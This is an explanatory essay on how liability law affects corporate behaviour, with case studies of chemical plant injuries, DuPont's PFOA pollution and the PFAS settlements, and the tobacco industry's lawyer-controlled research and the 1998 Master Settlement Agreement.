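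The injury counts also varied widely, averaging about 13 per state per year with a standard deviation of 54. One bad accident could sharply raise a state's count for the year and prompt its legislature to act, and injuries would then probably fall whatever law it passed.

### What happened at small plants

Alberini and Austin also examined which plants were associated with injuries under each rule. They defined a small plant as one with fewer than 20 employees.

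| Rule in the state | 1% more small plants | 1% more large plants |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 1.24% more injuries | No clear change |
| Negligence | No clear change | 1.73% more injuries |

This pattern would appear if, in states with strict liability, large companies had moved dangerous work to small ones. Part of it would also appear if strict liability had only made large plants more careful, because small firms with little to lose would have had less reason to change and would have accounted for more of the remaining injuries.

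Small plants made up 67% of manufacturing plants in 1987 and 70% in 1995, and their share was about the same in states with either rule, which is evidence against a large wave of new subcontractors. In a later version of the work, Austin and Alberini (2001) concluded that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes but had not necessarily become more numerous. Existing small firms could have taken on the dangerous work instead.

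The data could not settle the question because they described plants, not the companies that owned them. A plant with 15 workers might belong to a corporation worth billions, and the spill database usually did not identify the firm responsible. Testing whether companies use small subsidiaries to avoid liability requires data that link each plant to its parent company.

### Parent companies after Bestfoods

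A corporation's shareholders, including a parent company, normally lose no more than they invested. Superfund weakened this protection by making the "operator" of a contaminated site liable. Some federal appeals courts treated a parent as the operator if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the ability to. Others used a narrower test.

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court chose the narrower approach. A parent was liable as an operator only if it had itself run the polluting facility, for example in a joint venture with the subsidiary. Owning the subsidiary and overseeing its business were not enough. The ruling gave parents new protection in regions where courts had used the broad tests, but it changed little elsewhere.

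*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used this difference to study 6,953 parent companies, which had an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. It compared plants in the two kinds of region before and after the ruling, adjusting for changes that affected each parent and each chemical. A parent's general decision to cut costs, or a new national rule on a particular solvent, would therefore not account for the result.

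In the five years after *Bestfoods*, plants whose parent companies had gained protection increased their toxic releases to the ground by 5% to 9% compared with other plants. They did not measurably increase production or employment, but they did 15% to 17% less pollution-prevention work on the production process, such as modifying equipment or improving reaction conditions. Akey and Appel found no such change in operating practices like record-keeping.

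This is some of the clearest evidence that liability affects engineering, because it shows which work plants stopped doing. The increase was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay their debts, as expected, because a parent's protection matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay. It was also concentrated where parents were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Shares in the parents most exposed to the ruling rose by about 1% around the time the Court heard the case.

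The study measured pounds of chemicals, many of them disposed of in landfills, rather than injuries or contaminated wells. A pound in a well-lined landfill may do no harm. In addition, the ruling reduced liability, and a rule that increased it by the same amount might not have an equal and opposite effect, since a plant that has already installed better equipment may keep using it.

The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a much larger difference, with each additional layer of corporate hierarchy associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence than Akey and Appel's that corporate structure causes pollution, because companies with dirtier businesses may also have more complicated structures. Akey and Appel could observe what happened when the law changed and the plants stayed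 where they were.

### Making Texas drillers buy cover

If firms pollute more when they can avoid paying for the damage, making them pay should reduce pollution. Texas tried this with its oil and gas industry. An old well can leak oil and salty water into the ground unless its owner plugs it, and a small producer may go bankrupt before doing so. A 2001 law required producers to buy private cover for environmental costs they could not pay themselves. The price depended on the producer's safety record and its ability to pay for damage, according to the American Economic Association.

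In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used state records to compare how large and small producers responded. Small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially, and their output fell. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production. Some high-cost production disappeared, and Boomhower suggests that its harm may have exceeded its value.

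The requirement therefore reduced pollution partly by changing who did the work. Companies with few assets lost part of their cost advantage over larger rivals once they had to pay an insurer in advance. Ringleb and Wiggins thought the reverse had happened in hazardous industries during the 1970s.

Charging more to firms that cannot pay for damage may mean that a careful driller with few assets pays more than an equally careful rich one, and some safe firms may leave the industry. The evidence also comes from only one state and one industry, in which regulators license every producer and insurers can look up its record. But together with Michigan's experience insuring fuel tanks, it suggests that compulsory insurance can improve safety when its price depends on the risk.

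The cover also has to be large enough. Public Citizen's *Fueling Failure* examined the largest bankruptcies of oil and gas companies between 2018 and 2020. The drilling companies had bought $281 million in bonds, less than a fifth of their own $1.6 billion estimate of their environmental liabilities. The group, which campaigns against fossil fuel companies, cited a projection that cleaning up their more than 57,000 wells could cost as much as $10.3 billion, in which case the bonds would cover less than 3%.

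Large companies can also fail to pay. Akey and Appel report that the EPA made Superfund claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against the mining company Asarco and $2.1 billion against the chemical maker Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of those claims.

### DuPont's calculation

DuPont could afford to pay for the harm it caused, but it still had a financial reason to cause it. From 1951, its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon. PFOA is one of the PFAS, a large family of synthetic chemicals that repel water and grease and break down extremely slowly. By 1984, DuPont had found PFOA in nearby drinking water. Managers met that May to consider ways to reduce emissions, but judged none economically attractive. They reasoned that the company was already liable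 for 32 years of past operations, so the relevant cost was the additional liability from continuing.

Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales reconstructed this decision in 2017 from internal documents that emerged in lawsuits. They estimated that the pollution eventually cost DuPont around $1 billion. Preventing it would have cost less than the harm to people's health, so under Hand's rule DuPont should have prevented it. But they concluded that polluting was still the more profitable choice in 1984, under reasonable assumptions about the chance of getting caught.

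Delay explains much of this result. In 2017, DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,500 injury claims. If DuPont could earn 10% a year on its money, $29 million set aside in 1984 would have grown enough to cover the settlement. If managers had also put the chance of ever having to pay at one in five, the expected cost in 1984 would have been less than $6 million.

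A calculation like this depends heavily on the interest rate and on a probability that managers may never have written down. It shows how a company with ample assets can be under-deterred when a disease takes decades to appear and the company holds most of the evidence, but it does not prove that managers expected to profit from making people ill. Akey and Appel cite Shapira and Zingales for the point that a firm can be aware of its legal liability and still harm society.

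The lawsuits did produce knowledge about the hazard. A farmer whose cattle were dying sued DuPont in 1999, and his lawyer obtained company files on PFOA. A later settlement with local residents paid for an independent panel of scientists, who studied tens of thousands of people and found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. This research made the injury claims possible, but it came more than 20 years after DuPont first found the chemical in the water.

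### Chemours and the cost of PFAS

In 2015, DuPont spun off its Teflon business and other chemical operations as a new company, Chemours. Chemours took on much of DuPont's environmental liability and paid DuPont a dividend of about $3.9 billion. The spin-off could not have influenced how DuPont handled PFOA in 1984, but it left a smaller company to bear much of the cost.

Chemours sued DuPont in 2019, arguing that its former parent had greatly underestimated the liabilities it was passing on. Delaware's courts sent the dispute to private arbitration. By then DuPont had merged with Dow and the combined company had split into three, so some of the old DuPont's obligations now also involved Corteva, the agricultural company. Despite the separation from Chemours, DuPont still had to share certain PFAS costs under a 2021 agreement. Chemours agreed to pay half, and DuPont and Corteva the other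 half, up to a total of $4 billion.

| Agreed | Companies paying | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | DuPont and Chemours | People with PFOA injury claims | $671m |
| 2023 | Chemours, DuPont and Corteva | American water systems | $1.19bn |
| 2023 | 3M | American water systems | About $10.3bn, with payments until 2036 |
| 2025 | 3M | New Jersey | Up to $450m over 25 years |
| 2025 | Chemours, DuPont and Corteva | New Jersey | $875m over 25 years, plus cleanup funding |

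New Jersey's second settlement also required a $475 million reserve in case one of the companies went bankrupt or failed to meet its obligations. Like the Texas requirement, the reserve protects the public if a firm cannot pay, but it mostly covers pollution that has already happened.

Regulators did more to change the plants. DuPont phased out PFOA under a 2006 agreement between EPA and eight manufacturers, and replaced it with a related chemical, GenX. In 2017, residents of North Carolina learned that GenX from a Chemours plant was in the Cape Fear River, which supplied their drinking water. In 2019, Chemours signed an agreement with the state and an environmental group that had sued, and it installed about $100 million of equipment to destroy PFAS in the plant's exhaust gases at high temperature. This was a real investment in safety, but it came only after DuPont had replaced one hazardous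 chemical with another.

3M, which had supplied DuPont with PFOA, announced in 2000 that it would stop making it. DuPont responded by making its own in North Carolina, so 3M's withdrawal moved part of the hazard to another company. In December 2022, 3M said it would stop manufacturing all PFAS by the end of 2025. It faced thousands of lawsuits by then, but it also cited tightening regulation and changing demand. A few months later, EPA proposed strict drinking-water limits on PFOA and a related chemical.

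In 2024, EPA also designated the same two chemicals as hazardous substances under Superfund, which extended the law's cleanup liability to them. 3M must keep paying its water settlement for another decade after its deadline for ending PFAS production. Its exit will reduce pollution only to the extent that customers switch to safer materials instead of buying PFAS from other manufacturers.

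## Cigarettes, 1953 to 1994: lawyers take control of research

### The promise of 1954

Anyone could read the evidence against cigarettes in a newspaper, whereas DuPont held most of the evidence against PFOA for years. In 1953, Ernest Wynder and his colleagues reported that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice produced cancerous tumours. That December, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, because they could use research to sow doubt.

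In January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers. They said they believed their products did not injure health, and called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also promised to pay for research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

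Givelber (2005) points out in *Pure Smoke* that the companies' promise to study the danger added to their legal duties. They now had to study it with reasonable care, and smokers could say they had relied on the assurance. Courts were willing to hear such claims. In *Pritchard v. Liggett & Myers* (1961), a federal appeals court accepted that a cigarette maker could be negligent for failing to test for dangers or warn about them.

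The companies won anyway, by arguing that they could not have known smoking was dangerous but that the smoker had known and smoked regardless. *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation* (Levin, 1987) reported their boast that they had faced nearly 300 suits since the 1950s without losing a verdict or paying to settle. Heavy losses had driven the asbestos maker Manville and the maker of the Dalkon Shield contraceptive into bankruptcy court.

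For a cigarette company, never losing a case was worth far more than the damages in any single one. Suppose a smoker sues for $500,000, and a win would encourage 1,000 others to bring suits that cost the company $100,000 each. The company has more than $100 million at stake, while the smoker's lawyer, working for a third of the award, would earn less than $170,000. An R.J. Reynolds lawyer later boasted that the company had won by making the other side spend all of its money.

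Plaintiffs could also use a damaging experiment in every later trial, so the companies' lawyers took an interest in experiments before anyone ran them.

### Why lawyers feared the laboratory

In March 1966, American Tobacco's lawyers and scientists met to discuss what the company should study. A lawyer named Brown warned that if the company repeated, for example, Wynder's mouse experiment, which the industry had dismissed, a jury would conclude that such experiments were meaningful evidence. She also warned that jurors would compare any research programme with the scale of cancer and heart disease and find it "paltry". The company decided to study the chemistry of smoke and leave its effects on health to others.

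Some of the companies' scientists already knew a good deal, so the lawyers could not keep the companies ignorant. In November 1961, according to Kluger, a historian of the industry, Philip Morris's research director, Helmut Wakeham, told colleagues that his laboratory had found at least traces of 42 carcinogens in smoke. That year another of the company's scientists made eleven proposals in response to its president's request for a "defensive" health strategy. They included tobacco substitutes and products to counteract cancer, but not research into whether cigarettes caused it.

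Wakeham later testified about a "gentleman's agreement" among the companies not to do biological research in their own laboratories. He had written at the time that the industry's scientists could not contribute to work on the health problem "because of the liability suit situation".

Companies often broke the agreement. R.J. Reynolds ran an animal laboratory, the "mouse house", from 1965 to 1970, then closed it and laid off the scientists. One of them said Reynolds did not want to collect information that might be used against it. Company officials said the Council for Tobacco Research could do the work more efficiently. A toxicologist whom Reynolds's lawyers hired in 1985 blamed the closure on poor management and overspending. The scientist had lost a job and the toxicologist was working for the defence, so neither is an impartial witness.

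### How counsel controlled what the companies knew

The most detailed evidence comes from Brown & Williamson, the American subsidiary of British American Tobacco (BAT). In May 1994, according to *The Cigarette Papers* (University of California Press), an anonymous source sent 4,000 pages of the company's internal documents to Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco. He and his colleagues analysed them in a series of papers in the medical journal JAMA in 1995.

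Lawyers' control began with research outside the companies. Scientific advisers officially chose what the Council for Tobacco Research would fund, but lawyers picked its "special projects". The US Department of Justice alleged in its *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* that lawyers recommended these projects to each company, administered them and reported on them to the Committee of Counsel, a group of the industry's top lawyers. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) concluded that scientific merit played little role in the choice of projects. The industry used the results for publicity, to draw attention away from tobacco's dangers to health and to influence policymakers. For example, a study linking lung cancer to air pollution could help in court even if it revealed nothing about cigarettes.

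Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described this strategy in a 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch. He wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry had relied on "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

Lawyers also vetted the companies' own studies. In 1984 Kendrick Wells, a Brown & Williamson lawyer, wanted lawyers involved in all of BAT's work on smoking and health "from conception through every step of the activity". Two years later he noted that one BAT project, on how the respiratory tract retains smoke particles, might produce data that a plaintiff could use. Frontline's *Patrolling the Paper Trail* reproduces extracts from his memos. Guardino and Daynard (2007), in *Tobacco industry lawyers as "disease vectors"*, found that company lawyers had tried to influence what scientists believed and had told them not to publish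 potentially damaging results.

If a study went ahead, lawyers tried to keep its results out of court. Attorney–client privilege does not cover an ordinary laboratory report, nor does a related rule protecting material lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. *Lawyer control of internal scientific research to protect against products liability lawsuits* (Hanauer, Bero and colleagues, 1995) describes how Brown & Williamson's lawyers tried to bring all potentially damaging scientific documents under these protections. They could do this by having scientists send reports to the legal department, as though the research were part of preparing a defence.

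Doing research abroad also helped protect the companies. BAT did much of its research in England, where American plaintiffs had more trouble reaching it, but they could obtain reports sent to its subsidiary Brown & Williamson in Kentucky. Hanauer and colleagues found that the lawyers tried to keep sister companies' research from reaching the subsidiary. Some lawyers asked not to hear about the most sensitive studies. Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Cologne in 1971, where it could test smoke on animals outside the United States.

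Finally, lawyers at Brown & Williamson tried to remove documents they called "deadwood" from the scientific files. In 1980, Samuel Witt, a lawyer at R.J. Reynolds, asked market researchers whether their files held any "smoking guns", such as a memo suggesting that smokers would be wise to choose low-tar brands. He answered that of course they did not, and said he was there to make sure it stayed that way. Givelber interprets this as a hint to purge the files, but Witt may have meant only that staff should write carefully in future, since he told them to assume that their words would end up in the newspapers.

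### How far the documents can be trusted

The Brown & Williamson papers probably over-represent material that mattered in lawsuits, because the first of them came from a paralegal who had worked on the company's documents for its lawyers. Times Higher Education's *Stubbing out the truth* describes how the collection grew to about 10,000 pages, with additions from Congress, a former BAT chief scientist and Brown & Williamson itself, which released documents to counter press stories. The papers are good evidence of what lawyers asked for, but weaker evidence of how often scientists obeyed. BAT, for example, continued basic research well after 1966.

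Researchers also cannot read every company document. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Privileged and Confidential Documents* explains that the records of six companies include documents the companies withheld as privileged.

One of the JAMA papers, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), argues that the lawyers cannot have believed the company's public denials, because a company that truly doubted that smoking caused disease would not have worried about new research. But Brown had warned that jurors might misread an experiment, which was a reason to worry whether or not smoking caused disease. Better evidence in the same paper shows that Brown & Williamson and BAT had recognized more than 30 years earlier that nicotine is addictive and that smoke is "biologically active", the industry's euphemism for carcinogenic.

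Guardino and Daynard go further and conclude that tobacco-related diseases spread partly because of the lawyers' tactics. Their sources can establish the tactics but not how many people became ill as a result. Independent scientists were publishing strong evidence against smoking throughout this period, and nobody knows how many more smokers would have quit if the companies had confirmed it.

In Britain, the loser of a lawsuit usually pays the winner's costs, so smokers had much less reason to sue than in America. British companies still denied that smoking caused disease, which suggests that they had commercial reasons for doing so. However, a secret BAT paper of 1980 proposed admitting that smoking probably harmed some heavy smokers, and blamed "the severe constraint of the American legal position" for the company's lack of credibility. R.J. Reynolds's chief scientist and others lobbied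 BAT to keep to the industry's position, and it did. American lawsuits may therefore have affected what companies said in countries where they had little to fear from the courts.

In *The Assault on the Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Doctrine*, McDermott (2002) defended privilege because it encourages clients to speak frankly to their lawyers. He worked for Jones Day, a law firm that advised Reynolds. His argument is a good reason to protect a manager who asks whether a product is legal, but not an experiment that scientists would have done without a lawyer's help.

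### Liggett's XA cigarette

Liggett, which had not signed the Frank Statement, secretly hired the consulting firm Arthur D. Little to repeat Wynder's mouse experiment. When the tumours appeared again, Liggett looked for a way to prevent them. The Los Angeles Times' *Trial May Shed Light On Demise Of 'Safer' Cigarette* (1998) reports that Liggett spent more than $15 million and tested over 200 additives. The company found that small amounts of magnesium nitrate and palladium, a metal used in catalytic converters, destroyed a group of carcinogens in the smoke. Tar from the treated tobacco produced up to 100% fewer tumours on mice.

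Liggett called the new cigarette XA and obtained its first patent in 1977. The company badly needed a success, because its market share had fallen from more than 20% to under 3%. It thought XA could quickly win 2% of the market, which would have increased Liggett's sales by at least two thirds, and it bought large stocks of palladium.

Joseph Greer, general counsel of Liggett's tobacco division, opposed launching XA. Liggett had always dismissed mouse-skin experiments in court, and he wrote in 1977 that selling a cigarette based on them would risk "vast amounts of monetary liability". He ordered that a lawyer attend every XA meeting and that the law department collect all notes, so that the company could claim privilege. In October 1978, the scientist James Mold was about to present XA to the press at a cancer congress in Buenos Aires when Greer called and stopped him. Liggett then tried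 to license the cigarette to European makers, but none wanted it.

Greer's fear was rational. XA could earn money only from future sales, but plaintiffs could use it as an admission about every cigarette Liggett had ever sold, including those from the years when the company held a fifth of the market. They could also ask why Liggett had not sold XA sooner. A new company with no past customers would have had much less to lose.

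There were other reasons to drop XA. Liggett could not easily promote a safer cigarette without making health claims, which the Federal Trade Commission might challenge. XA did nothing to prevent heart disease or emphysema, and tests on mouse skin did not prove that it would protect human lungs. Reynolds had abandoned its own palladium filter partly because it calculated that commercial use would exhaust the world's palladium supply within a year, though Mold disputed that supply was a problem. Nobody knows whether smokers would have liked XA, because it never went on sale.

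These objections do not explain Greer's conduct in Buenos Aires. Liggett's scientists had planned the press conference to solve the problem of health claims, since journalists could report the results without any advertising. According to Lawrence Meyer, a former outside lawyer for Liggett, Greer worried that the company could no longer abandon the project once the news was out. Meyer said this while helping states that were suing the industry, and Greer had died in 1985. But Greer's own memo, written at the time of the decision, supports the same explanation.

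Mold also said that a Philip Morris executive had threatened retribution if XA went on sale. Liggett's president, supposedly Mold's source, denied it. The evidence about the rest of the industry is weaker. In 2006, a federal judge ruled against the companies on most points but found no proof that they had deliberately chosen not to market less hazardous cigarettes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

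Fear of lawsuits may also have held back work on cigarettes that go out by themselves, which could prevent house fires. A 1983 BAT document recorded that the Tobacco Institute had recently decided not to work actively on them "for product liability reasons". Cost may have been a factor too. Reynolds estimated in 1988 that the change would require $200 million to $300 million in new facilities.

### R.J. Reynolds's Premier

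Reynolds did put a safer design, Premier, on the market in 1988. Gerald Long, a senior executive, had proposed in 1981 a product that would look and taste like a cigarette but avoid its health problems. The smoker lit a heating element that warmed the tobacco without burning it, and inhaled mostly water and glycerol with nicotine. This eliminated many of the carcinogens that come from burning tobacco.

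Premier alarmed other companies' lawyers. William Ohlemeyer, of the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, wrote in 1987 that the industry had always maintained that no alternative design existed, and that Premier "seriously undercuts" this defence. The rule against using later repairs as evidence would not have helped the companies much. Plaintiffs can still use a repair to prove that a safer design was feasible if the defendant denies that it was, as the tobacco companies had for decades.

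Reynolds launched Premier anyway, but its lawyers let the sales staff promise "cleaner" smoke but not a safer cigarette, because calling Premier safer would imply that Reynolds's other brands were dangerous. If the company would not sell Premier as safe, an employee had asked during development, "do we need to be killing ourselves to make it so"?

By February 1989, shipments were 95% below forecast, and Reynolds withdrew Premier that month. Smokers disliked its taste and found it hard to draw on. Health groups also opposed it, and the American Medical Association led a campaign for the Food and Drug Administration to regulate it as a drug.

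Taste is the best explanation for Premier's failure, since the fear of lawsuits had not prevented its launch. The lawyers may have contributed by forbidding Reynolds to tell smokers the main reason to put up with the taste. But a later palladium cigarette, Omni, advertised "Reduced Carcinogens", and Givelber reported in 2005 that no safer cigarette had won broad acceptance. This suggests that franker advertising would not have saved Premier.

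Brown & Williamson's lead lawyer later told a Minnesota jury that the industry had spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to develop a safer cigarette, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Firms Tell Jury Charges Can't Be Proved*. But in 1989, Wells had rejected a suggestion that Brown & Williamson market cigarettes with lower "biological activity", arguing that science had not shown that smoking caused disease, so no cigarette could be safer than another.

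### Vents that lowered the test result

Most smokers who worried about their health bought "light" cigarettes. Makers achieved low tar ratings partly by punching tiny holes in the filter paper, so that each puff drew in air that diluted the smoke.

The official American test, which dates from 1967, used a machine that took a 35-millilitre puff once a minute. But a smoker who craves nicotine can take larger or more frequent puffs, or cover some of the vents with lips or fingers. The table assumes that the vents supply half of each puff when open and a third when half of them are covered.

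| Who is smoking | Vents | Puffs | Size of puff | Undiluted smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | None | 10 | 35 ml | 350 ml |
| Machine | Open | 10 | 35 ml | 175 ml |
| Smoker taking more and larger puffs | Open | 14 | 50 ml | 350 ml |
| Smoker taking larger puffs | Half covered | 10 | 50 ml | 333 ml |

The vents halve the machine's reading, but a smoker who compensates inhales about as much smoke as the machine drew from the cigarette without vents. Givelber quotes the National Cancer Institute's eventual conclusion that light cigarettes "do not reduce the health risks of smoking".

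Some public health officials had also believed that low-tar cigarettes were less harmful. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that the Institute ran its own programme to develop a less hazardous cigarette and invited tobacco companies to help plan it. The programme's head, Gio Gori, argued that people could safely smoke limited numbers of very weak cigarettes, but later recognized that smokers compensated. The Department of Justice alleged that the companies had known about compensation for decades. BAT distinguished "health-image" cigarettes from "health-oriented" ones that might actually cause less disease.

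Lawyers did not let the companies say that light cigarettes were safer. Witt told Reynolds's market researchers that they could not reassure smokers "because of two words: product liability". A tar rating from an official test could reassure them without a health claim that a plaintiff could quote. But explicit claims would have been false and would probably have sold even more light cigarettes. Givelber therefore guesses that the fear of lawsuits did public health more good than harm here. It restrained the advertising, although it did not make the cigarettes safer.

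### *Cipollone* and the warning label

From 1966, federal law required a health warning on every cigarette pack. The warning also helped the companies in court. A smoker who claimed that a company should have warned her had to show that a warning would have made her quit, and jurors could ask why she had ignored the label. In 1985, Reynolds's lawyers planned to show juries a timeline comparing the industry's research with published studies, to suggest that the public had known roughly as much as the companies did.

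The law of defective products offered smokers little help. In 1965 the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, said that ordinary cigarettes were not defective merely because they were dangerous. Plaintiffs therefore relied mostly on claims of negligence, misleading advertising and failure to warn.

Rose Cipollone had smoked for about 40 years when she died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family's suit against Liggett, Philip Morris and Lorillard went to trial in Newark in February 1988 and made Mold's testimony about XA public. In June, the jury ordered Liggett to pay her husband $400,000, the first award of damages against a cigarette company over a smoker's death. The jury based the award on Liggett's advertising before 1966. It also found that Liggett should have warned her about the danger, but held her 80% responsible, so her family received nothing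 for that claim.

The companies then tried to make the family pay part of about $235,000 in expenses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). One of the family's lawyers replied that the companies' wealth and power had made the case expensive. An appeals court overturned the award in 1990, and the family eventually dropped the suit, according to *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*.

Before they did, the US Supreme Court decided in 1992 how the warning label affected such suits. In 1969, Congress had barred states from imposing their own health-based requirements on cigarette advertising. The Court held that this barred claims that a company's advertising after that date should have carried stronger warnings, but it allowed claims for fraud, conspiracy and broken promises. Only four justices fully supported this compromise. According to Wikipedia's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*,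 three justices dissented because they would have allowed all the claims, and two because they would have barred them all.

The label thus gave companies a legal defense as well as warning smokers. Philip Morris USA and R.J. Reynolds (2015) were still citing *Cipollone* to stop a plaintiff from arguing that the warnings after July 1969 had been inadequate. But the ruling left companies open to suits over their testing and research, and over what they had conspired to hide. To win those suits, plaintiffs needed the documents that the industry's lawyers had worked for decades to keep out of court.

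## Cigarettes, 1994 to today: disclosure, settlement and regulation

### The leak and the states' suits

The leaked Brown & Williamson papers, which a paralegal named Merrell Williams had copied, became public in 1994. *The Tobacco Deal* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1998) says the papers helped a Florida smoker win a verdict in 1996. An appeals court overturned the verdict, but the state's supreme court restored it in 2000.

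States began suing in the same year as the leak. Mississippi and Minnesota sought to recover what they had spent treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health programme for the poor. The companies usually argued that smokers knew the risk, but this defence was weaker against a state, which had not chosen to take that risk. Florida passed a law in 1994 that barred the defence and let the state prove its losses with statistics instead of patient by patient.

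Liggett, the company that had abandoned the XA cigarette, broke with the other cigarette companies in March 1996. It was close to bankruptcy and had little to lose, so it settled cheaply with five states, admitted that smoking was dangerous and promised to hand over secret industry documents. By early 1997, investors valued R.J. Reynolds's American cigarette business at only about $1 billion, less than the company expected the business to earn in the rest of that year. The four largest companies started negotiating that April.

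### Minnesota and the privileged documents

Minnesota's lawyers concentrated on getting documents. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) describes the fight from the winning side, with detailed references to court orders. Brown & Williamson, which had produced 1,350 pages in all its earlier cases, produced more than four million in this one. The defendants together produced about 35 million.

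To search this mass of documents, Minnesota asked for the indexes that the companies' lawyers had made. Reynolds said its index had cost $90 million. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick ordered the companies to hand over basic entries such as dates, authors and titles. He calculated that without them, five lawyers reading a page a minute would need nine years to read the nine million pages he then expected.

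The companies still withheld more than 230,000 documents as privileged. Privilege does not protect advice that helps a client commit a crime or fraud, and in May 1997 Fitzpatrick found enough evidence of fraud to put the companies' claims of privilege in doubt. He had a court-appointed lawyer, Mark Gehan, examine the documents by category, using samples. In *Report of Special Master*, Gehan found substantial evidence that industry lawyers were "a driving force behind the direction of and the suppression of scientific research". In February 1998 he recommended releasing about 39,000 documents. The companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court, which refused in April, during the trial, to block the release.

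One of the documents was a 1955 report on smoking and lung cancer by a Reynolds scientist, which the company had logged as work for its legal department. In a 1969 memo, reported by the Associated Press, Reynolds's research director told the lawyers he would remove research reports from the files if the company's defence required it. A defence lawyer replied that the documents had been preserved and were now in court. He had a point, but their survival also shows the weakness of relying on privilege for legal protection, because a single ruling can release decades of privileged documents at once.

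The companies settled with Minnesota in May 1998, just before the jury was due to start deliberating. They agreed to pay the state about $6.1 billion over 25 years.

### What the 1998 settlement required

The companies had tried for a national deal in June 1997, offering large payments in return for protection from lawsuits. The deal needed an act of Congress, and the bill failed in the Senate a year later. In November 1998, the companies signed a narrower Master Settlement Agreement with the 46 states that had not already settled, for a reported $206 billion. The agreement ended those states' claims but left individual smokers free to sue.

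Only $2.4 billion of this was a lump sum, which the companies divided by market value rather than by the harm each had done. They pay the rest annually, with no end date. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement*, the payments rise by at least 3% a year for inflation and shrink when the companies sell fewer cigarettes. Bulow and Klemperer expected them to level off at about 35 cents a pack, and the New Mexico Legislature (2013) later put them at about 50 cents. The big companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack on the day the deal was signed.

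A company outside the agreement could have undercut these prices, since a pack cost only about 20 cents to make. To encourage small manufacturers to join, the agreement exempted them from payments on sales up to 125% of their 1997 level. It also called for states to pass a law requiring companies that stayed out to put an amount per pack similar to what members paid into escrow, as security against future claims. Bulow and Klemperer estimated that outsiders would end up at a 20-cent disadvantage per pack because these deposits were not tax-deductible. A state that did not pass the law could lose all its settlement money.

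*Enforcing State Tobacco Laws*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), defends these laws as a way to stop prices that "fail to internalize the health care costs" of smoking. That is a reasonable aim, since smokers who switch to a cheaper brand are no healthier. But the laws also protect the profits of the companies the states had sued, and the states came to depend on those companies' sales. Asked what would happen if virtually everyone quit, North Dakota's attorney general, Heidi Heitkamp, told the North Dakota Legislature (1999) that there would probably be no money.

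The agreement also banned billboards, cartoons such as Joe Camel, branded merchandise and paid placement in films. Bulow and Klemperer thought this would cost shareholders little, because companies spent most of the profit they expected from new smokers on competing for them. The bans did not cover coupons and payments to retailers, which together made up about two thirds of the industry's $5.1 billion marketing budget in 1996.

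The *Master Settlement Agreement* closed the Council for Tobacco Research, gave the public access to the industry's documents and prohibited agreements to suppress research, but it did not require any company to do research.

### A tax on every pack

Bulow and Klemperer explained why companies would accept such large payments. If every large company owes the same amount per pack, all of them can raise prices together, and smokers cover most of the cost. Companies that agreed on such a price rise among themselves would break antitrust law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Proposed Tobacco Settlement* also concluded that the payments in the 1997 proposal would largely work like a tax.

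Their estimate for the 1997 proposal started from sales of 24 billion packs a year at about $2 each, with a profit of 33 cents a pack. They assumed that a 10% price rise cuts sales by 4% and that companies pass the whole payment on to customers. The last column shows the results of the same method for the 1998 agreement.

| | 1997 proposal | 1998 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per pack | 62 cents | 35 cents |
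| Price increase | 31% | 17.5% |
| Fall in sales | 12% | 7% |
| Companies' lost profit a year | $1.0bn | $0.6bn |
| Money collected a year | $13bn | $7.8bn |

On these assumptions, the companies lose about 7 cents for every dollar the states collect. Most of the $206 billion settlement comes from smokers, whose illnesses led to the suits, so it punishes the companies less than its size suggests. It does make the price of smoking reflect more of its cost, which should reduce smoking. It is less clear how closely the payments match that cost. Bulow later found no link between each state's payments and its Medicaid costs, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007). Viscusi and Hersch cite estimates that smoking saves governments money overall because smokers die earlier, though these leave out the value of the lost years to the smokers.

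The payments give companies no reason to make cigarettes less harmful. A company that could halve the harm for 5 cents a pack would still owe 35 cents a pack, so the change would only add to its costs. If the payment were proportional to harm, the company would save 17.5 cents a pack in payments and make the change. The states had also given up future claims for treatment costs, so reducing illness among smokers would not lower the company's liability to the states in court either.

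Bulow and Klemperer made this criticism of the 1997 proposal and the Senate bill, and it applies equally to the flat payment in the final agreement. They suggested a tax that rose with a cigarette's tar and nicotine. But if these were measured with the official smoking machine, the tax would have rewarded makers for punching more holes in filters, so it would have needed a better test.

### Did people smoke less?

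The economist Theodore Keeler and colleagues estimated in 2004 that the settlement's price increases had cut cigarette consumption by 8.3%, close to the 7% in the table. They found that companies had increased advertising and promotion, which offset between a third and a little over half of the reduction.

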